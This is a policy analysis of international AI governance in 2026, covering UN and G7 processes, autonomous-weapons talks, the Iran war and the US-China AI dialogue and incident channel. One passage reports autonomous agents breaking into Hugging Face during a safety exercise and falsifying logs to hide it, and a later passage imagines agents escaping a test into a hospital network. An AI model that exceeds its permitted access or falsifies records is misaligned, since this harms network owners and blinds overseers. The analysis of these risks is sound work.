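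The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, so a model that passes a test in English may be less safe in another language. The AI judge's reliability also varied. The participants concluded that future tests need translations that fit the local culture, better instructions for AI judges and clearer guidelines for human judges.

These findings are useful for any agreement that depends on testing. If the United States and China agreed to release only models that had passed certain tests, they would need to know that passing in English meant the same as passing in Mandarin. But the exercise restrained nobody, because the models were already public and no release depended on the result. The countries that took part also trust each other far more than the United States and China do.

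### Reporting through the G7 and talking at the UN

The G7's voluntary Hiroshima process began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code through a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* expects companies to report on their Delhi pledges through the same system. Regular reports in one format would partly address Wang and colleagues' complaint that the White House created no way to monitor its commitments. However, companies write their own answers and no outside auditor checks them, so the reports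 are a better guide to how companies want to be seen than to what they do.

Unlike the G7 and the network of institutes, the United Nations includes China and nearly every other country. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. It summarises the evidence in an annual report that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss such evidence. Its remit excludes military AI, which governments discuss in separate forums. Meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

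Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the panel could help rivals agree on the facts. Its work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that came out of the Bletchley summit. A report by American and Chinese experts might persuade both countries' leaders that neither country could safely control a superintelligence, which would make the race more like a stag hunt. But the United States opposed the panel from the start, so the panel's findings are less likely to change American leaders' minds. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

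On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't compel countries to negotiate. The United States would probably resist a framework with centralised oversight, which Kratsios had rejected in Delhi nine months earlier.

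Guterres could at least start from the broad agreement in what international bodies have written. Turobov studied 1,041 documents from nine of these bodies and found that their priorities were similar. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, looks more closely at 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD. The three researchers used ChatGPT to help identify themes, then reviewed the themes by hand. From 2016 to 2018, the organisations mostly wrote about the promise of AI. Ethical principles became more prominent from 2019, and attempts to balance innovation with governance from 2022. The paper recommends cooperation in agriculture, education, healthcare, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity, where the benefits are clear and the security concerns smaller.

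This is limited evidence about the main rivals. The OECD and NATO produced 508 of the 714 documents (71 percent), and China belongs to neither, so much of the agreement is among the United States and its partners. Apart from cybersecurity, the recommended fields also have little to do with competition in frontier AI.

### The calendar and the pace of AI

AI has advanced faster during these three years of diplomacy than before them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and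 harder set of tasks. METR now estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, whereas in 2025 it estimated that they had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2 to the power of 12/3.6). They would have grown more than fivefold in the nearly nine months between the Delhi summit and the Paris Call. If countries met Guterres's deadline and the trend continued, their framework would apply to models with ten times the time horizon of those available when he made his speech. So an annual summit is a poor place to set detailed limits on AI, but it could still authorize a standing body, such as the network of institutes, to update them.

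The acceleration doesn't prove that the summits and institutes had no effect. Suppose that without them, horizons would have doubled every 3.3 months instead of every 3.6, and so grown tenfold in 11 months instead of 12. They would then have slowed AI by about 8 percent, but the actual figures alone wouldn't show it. It is equally uncertain whether the summits made things worse. Investment rose after Paris and Delhi, but it might have risen just as much without them.

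Time horizons are also the wrong measure for judging most of these texts. The governments at Bletchley asked for research and transparency, and the companies at Seoul promised tests and thresholds. A developer could do much more safety work without visibly changing the time horizon of its next model, especially if it hired more people to do the work in parallel. Any effect these bodies have had is more likely to appear in what companies test and disclose, and the studies of company pledges suggest at most some effect there.

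The content of the four summits' declarations is a better reason to doubt that the summits slowed AI. They contain no request that developers train models more slowly or stay below a fixed level of capability. The nearest thing to a limit is the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, which applies only if a company decides that the model has crossed the company's own threshold.

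Researchers could learn more by comparing companies that signed the White House commitments at different times. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. If the pledges changed behaviour, each group's testing and disclosure should have improved soon after it signed, compared with companies that had not yet signed. Because the later groups differ from the first in size and business, researchers would need to measure how much each company's own practices changed. That would require records from before 2023, which many of these companies never published.

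## Agreements on military AI

The UN's new dialogue on AI excludes military uses, so governments discuss those elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States wrote a declaration of principles and invited other states to endorse it. UN members are meeting in Geneva and New York to discuss rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The principles from the summits and the American declaration are non-binding, but the UN talks could end in a treaty.

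### Principles for responsible use

More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action" at the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. It also reports that neither China nor the United States endorsed the "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

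The number of signatories in 2026 depends on the date of the count. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the summit. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. Even on the highest count, support has fallen by more than a quarter since Seoul. Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the list, while Ukraine, Pakistan and Turkey are on it.

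The Pathways to Action contains 20 principles. Signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". RSIS found that the text omits three of the five core recommendations made by an expert commission linked to the summits: a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

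Nuclear-armed states have resisted a UN demand for human control over nuclear command systems. The General Assembly adopted the demand in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The United States and China had affirmed human control over nuclear decisions to each other in 2024, so some of the opposition may have been to letting other states set the terms.

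RSIS links the fall in support to the summit's delay from 2025, worsening relations between the United States and China, and tension between the United States and Europe over Greenland. The burden of complying probably doesn't explain the fall, because the text requires so little.

The United States proposed its own principles in February 2023. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the text, which has ten measures. They include legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, rigorous testing, a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, and training staff not to trust a system's output too readily. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration in November 2023. The number had risen to 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024.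 The endorsing states planned three working groups at that meeting, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

| Text | States in favour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
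| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee vote) | 164 | For | Abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 (full Assembly) | 164 | Against | Abstained |

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict weapons such as mines, booby traps and blinding lasers. Members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023, they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements" of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

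The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their text by consensus in September 2026. Their Dutch chair summarises it in an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the law of war applies, and requires enough human judgment and control to comply with that law. It also lists measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability.

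Russia, the United States and others weakened the draft before they accepted it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. The loss of design and development matters most for an arms race, because a rule that covers only use lets states build and stockpile any weapons they like, and rivals will prepare for the weapons they see stockpiled. Some risk-reduction measures still apply to earlier stages of a weapon's life.

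Support looks much stronger in the General Assembly, where states decide by majority vote. In 2023, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). Similar resolutions received 161 votes in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024; 2025). In October 2026, the committee approved another by 163 votes to 5.

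The full Assembly then votes again. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, it passed the resolutions with 152 votes in 2023 and 166 in 2024. The 2025 resolution passed with 164. These totals show no trend, and some of the variation probably comes from absent delegations.

The United States changed its position more, voting for the first resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the other countries that voted no in October 2026.

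The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries favoured such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

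Members instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the group had to produce only elements of an instrument. However, any resulting rules will again need every member's consent.

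### How one state can block a treaty

Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of its 128 members can block a proposal, including a treaty. Standards committees also seek consensus, but they can overrule a determined minority in a later vote. The convention's members have no such vote, so the states with the most advanced weapons can veto limits on those weapons.

Negotiators will also remove the passages that Russia or the United States dislikes if they know either government can veto the whole document. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

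A state can also obstruct the procedure instead of the treaty. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the November conference to cancel some formal meetings. As a result, members could not hold their regular five-year review of the existing protocols. The year before, their annual meeting had skipped its general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

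A state that opposes limits therefore has good reason to stay in the talks. In September, Russia praised the experts' work and supported a new mandate, but said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also argued that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive. The United States had wanted the next mandate to last five years, according to heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Some legal and technical questions need more time, but a five-year mandate would have put off any decision on limits until 2031.

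India, Japan and South Korea defend the convention because it includes the major military powers. A modest rule that the United States, Russia and China all follow could restrain more weapons than a strict one they ignore. The September text shows that they can agree on something, and the American delegate welcomed its definition of autonomous weapons as an advance the group had long failed to make. But the argument depends on the powers eventually accepting a rule that changes what they do, and the elements they have accepted so far are not binding.

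Negotiations can start without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members, at least 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Human Rights Watch reports that 70 members had backed negotiations by September, but some of them may still be unwilling to bypass the major powers. It is also unclear how much a conference would achieve, because Article 8 requires it to adopt protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention, which was by consensus. Opponents could therefore argue that they still had a veto over any new protocol.

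### A treaty without the major powers

Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. Nobody could block such a treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined. The 163 votes for the October resolution are a poor guide to how many states would join, because a General Assembly vote commits a government to little. By September, only 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate.

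Supporters think a treaty can influence countries that do not join it. Georgia Hinds, a legal expert at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told heise online that disarmament treaties create a stigma, affect exports and send signals to industry. For example, a drone maker in a member state might have to stop selling certain systems abroad, and banks might refuse to finance them.

The landmine treaty gives this argument only partial support. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, but that restraint began six years before the treaty. In 2024 it approved sending such mines to Ukraine, where Russia had used them extensively. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Members may give up a weapon only while they feel safe from neighbours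 that have not joined.

Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise than landmines. People can recognise a landmine, and its victims are evidence that someone used it. But a drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that a person steers, and a software update can turn one into the other. Vaynman and Volpe put drones among the technologies for which arms control is hardest, partly for this reason. Autonomous weapons are also becoming more useful, because they can keep working when an enemy jams their radio link.

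A treaty that regulates autonomy instead of banning it would be easier to join. Germany and France favour a ban on weapons entirely beyond human control and rules for other systems with autonomous functions. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, even though autonomous weapons are already in use in its war with Russia. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot control, so banning such weapons might change little. Any restraint would have to come from the rules for other systems, such as rules on how closely a person must supervise an attack.

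Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an internet governance expert who observed the Geneva talks, doubts that anything will change while the leading AI powers think they can win the race in autonomous weapons. He suggests that a shock like the Cuban missile crisis might change their minds. Until then, a treaty among willing states would mainly restrain countries that are not leading the race. It could still slow the spread of these weapons, and the major powers could join it later.

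### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, about three weeks after the summit in Coruña. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

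The cause of the Minab strike is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike and had said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

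The strike's implications for the norms depend on its cause. Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without any AI. If officers ignored warnings, the failure was in the chain of command, which should be responsible under both the REAIM texts and the American declaration. If they relied too much on the software, they made the mistake that the declaration's training measure is supposed to prevent.

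The speed of the campaign also raises the question of how carefully people checked the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people would have worked in parallel and planners could have chosen some targets long before. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have given each target about 14 minutes of one person's time, and a hundred could have given it 2.4 hours. None of the texts sets a minimum review time, so an army could comply with the principle of human responsibility in either case.

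Even if the UN talks had already produced a treaty, it might not have covered Maven. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas Maven helps people choose targets. Heise online notes that the September elements leave out AI target selection of the kind the Israeli army used in Gaza. The REAIM principles and the American declaration do cover such target selection, but neither has an outside body that could investigate a strike. The Pentagon is investigating itself, and these texts do not require it to publish its findings.

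One war cannot show that the norms had no effect. Without the norms, American forces might have taken even less care, and nobody knows how many mistakes their reviews prevented. But Minab shows that a government can endorse principles on testing, training and accountability without outsiders being able to tell whether it followed them.

### Whether any state has changed a programme

There is no good public evidence that any state has cancelled, delayed or redesigned a military AI programme because of these texts. The United States updated its directive on autonomous weapons shortly before it proposed the Political Declaration, and the declaration built on existing American policy. American compliance would therefore mostly show that the country did what it had already planned.

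The declaration could matter more to smaller armed forces that had no procedures. If an army begins to test AI systems or train operators because its government endorsed the text, it is doing more safety work, even if it doesn't slow down. Researchers could look for such changes in the weapons-review procedures of endorsing states. In Geneva, India and the United States suggested that governments exchange information on how they apply the existing rules. These exchanges could supply some of the data, although governments would choose what to disclose.

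Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet in widespread use. Their limited use does not show that the talks have restrained armies, because none of the texts that states have adopted so far forbids using such drones, and armies also hold back weapons that are unreliable, expensive or hard to supply.

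## The talks between the United States and China

Talks between the United States and China need only two governments to agree, and those two have authority over most of the leading AI developers. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, by comparison, any one of 128 governments can block an agreement. Since 2024, the US-China talks have produced a handful of short statements on AI. Each government usually publishes its own account, so it matters whether a promise appears in both accounts, in only one, or only in an official's later remarks to reporters.

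### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. Both sides described an exchange of views on the risks, but the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

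Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is the clearest promise about AI the two countries have made to each other, but it probably changed little. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and China had never announced a plan to let AI decide. The promise also doesn't cover the systems that would warn a leader of an attack, so a leader could make the decision personally and still rely on a false alarm from an AI.

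Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Ten days later, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, argued that the meeting had nevertheless helped bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue. The mood was not very cooperative. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

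### A dialogue and an incident channel

An accident made the subject more urgent. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

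On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI with an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who don't work for any state. Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at a summit in Washington later that week.

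The two governments' written accounts of the summit largely match. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese one. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither sets limits on what anyone may build.

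The two governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry kept using its own term and said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The term itself matters little, but the episode shows why one government's account of an agreement is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

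The Chinese ministry also said that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

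The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first round had taken place under the trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Its leaders are therefore senior and meet often, but the dialogue is also exposed to trade disputes, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

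### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official Chinese account from the news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi calls for closer "communication and coordination" to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but published no timetable.

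The United States had not published its own account of the meeting when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described it. The American version is known from spoken remarks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

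Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more specific claim Bessent made the same day, that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi's words about human control don't mention the military.

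Even if both presidents meant their agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, they would still have to define human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In a campaign like the one against Iran, with more than 1,000 targets in a day, one approval could cover all of them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

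At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. This is consistent with joint guardrails if he objects to global institutions but not to a deal between two powers. Beijing would prefer to include more countries. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, calls for more countries to have a voice in AI governance. A deal between two governments would be quicker to negotiate, but it would leave out developers in other countries.

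### Whether the November exchange took place

There is no public sign that the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported beforehand that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption to an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. Neither government appeared to have announced a result by 5 December.

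Washington may count the conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent said in September that officials would meet there, and The Korea Times took the November date to refer to the leaders' meeting. Alternatively, the officials may have met privately or postponed their meeting. In each case, the public still doesn't know how the incident channel will work.

Bessent had set out a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. No published text shows that they have done so.

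### What an incident channel needs

Suppose AI agents from an American company escape during a test and enter the network of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice and tell the US government. Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and reach someone in Beijing with the authority and technical knowledge to act. That person needs enough detail to block the agents and to judge whether the intrusion was an accident.

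Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules do this only partly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law's definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules apply mainly to the operator of the damaged network, not to the developer whose model caused the damage.

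The next question is how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. If the threshold is too low, officials will send so many notices that nobody reads them carefully. Setting it too high means the other side may find an intrusion before it receives any notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests a lower threshold, which an agent would meet by gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Under Chan's threshold, one government might never tell the other about an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

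The contacts also have to answer when the other side calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two militaries had a telephone link. Triolo thinks the AI channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would add a fast way to reach both leaders about incidents that affect nuclear command systems.

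A government's claim that an intrusion was an accident proves little, because an attacker would make the same claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five such intrusions is deliberate. If attackers always claim an accident, the claim leaves the chance of an attack at 20 percent. Suppose also that a government reporting a real accident can supply convincing technical evidence 90 percent of the time, while an attacker can fake it 10 percent of the time. Seeing the evidence then lowers the chance of an attack to about 3 percent (0.02/0.74). If attackers can fake it 60 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 14 percent. The false logs at Hugging Face are therefore a serious problem for a channel, since the company's own records may be wrong even if the company is honest.

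Good evidence may also expose secrets, as it does in arms inspections. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender could limit a notice to the times, network addresses and behaviour of the escaped agents, and leave out the model's design. Even these details could help a hostile recipient find security weaknesses, so the two sides would need rules on how the recipient may use them.

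| Part of the channel | What is publicly known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agreement to have a channel | In both governments' September accounts |
| Domestic reporting duties | Partial rules, not designed for this channel |
| Threshold for notifying | None published |
| Named contacts | None published, although Bessent and He lead the dialogue |
| Protection of secrets | No published rules |
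| Deadlines, and consequences of staying silent | None published |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Some arrangements may be secret, which would be normal for contact details, but companies can't follow a reporting threshold they haven't been told about.

Chinese negotiators seem to recognise the problem. Yuyuan Tantian, citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, says the September talks were short of time and left specific questions for November. It says a working channel would have to settle which events to report, how quickly, what to share and what happens if a government fails to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the same outlet that his state could try out cooperation first if Washington moved slowly.

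### Preventing escalation without slowing development

A crisis channel may do little to slow an arms race, as the Cold War hotline shows. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline may well have made an accidental war less likely, but over the next nine years the Soviet arsenal grew from about a hundred intercontinental missiles to roughly 1,500.

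The promises on nuclear and military decisions also mainly concern stability. They could restrain an army that might otherwise automate those decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than their adversaries. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI's recommendations. But an army can keep a person involved in these decisions and still buy as much AI as it likes.

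The channel could affect the pace of development indirectly. A run of serious notices might make both leaders more cautious about their own systems. The notices could also make them less cautious by revealing how capable a rival's unreleased models are. A government that trusts the channel to contain accidents may also worry less about causing them.

Talks on testing could restrain the race more directly. Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same tests, a careful company would lose less ground to its rivals. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices would not require either side to adopt the other's practices. He has also treated the pace of development as the companies' choice, blaming the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's management and saying that the laboratories "can slow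 down anytime they want to".

### A first step, a ceiling or a sideshow

Some observers see the talks as a first step. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied for now if each side explained which risks it sees and what it can do about them at home.

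Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suspects that the September results are already close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. If that is right, losing the lead could end his willingness to talk.

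Others think the talks make no difference to the rivalry. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen summit would not alter the American decision to compete with China. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, argues in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Beijing's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Plenty of evidence shows that the competition continues. Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). On 1 December, China's commerce ministry complained about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*).

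The sceptics are right about the pace of development so far, since neither government has accepted any limit on it. The talks can still be useful, because rivals who intend to keep racing most need a way to explain an accident. Two months is too short to judge whether the channel will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. An agreed threshold and a named office on each side would be better evidence of progress than another statement that the dialogue will continue.

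## Alliances formed to win the race

Some international coordination is meant to help one side win the AI race. The United States has aligned chip export controls with allies since 2022, and in December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that supply minerals, chips, energy and money for AI. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. None of these efforts limits how fast the participating countries develop AI. The export controls are meant to slow China, but they may also give it a reason to try harder.

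### How allies joined the chip controls

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS needed other countries' help to restrict the machines, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the 2022 controls as coordinated with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Each government wrote its own rules, which took effect in mid-2023.

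The United States could also press its allies because it claims legal authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS extended this authority to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip, and told exporters to presume that every machine does. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt because they had their own controls, but South Korea was not. Adopting its own controls therefore lets a government keep some say over what its companies sell, which the United States might otherwise decide.

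Western governments had run a similar embargo in the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994, a committee in Paris called CoCom agreed on lists of technologies that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Each member had a veto and enforced the lists under its own laws, so the embargo was only as strict as its most reluctant member. In the early 1980s, companies in Japan and Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. The embargo doesn't fully explain why the Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing, because its planned economy was also bad at making computers. CoCom's successor includes Russia and decides by consensus, which is one reason Washington now works with a few countries at a time or acts alone.

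### The November rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still pay a data centre in another country to run them. BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

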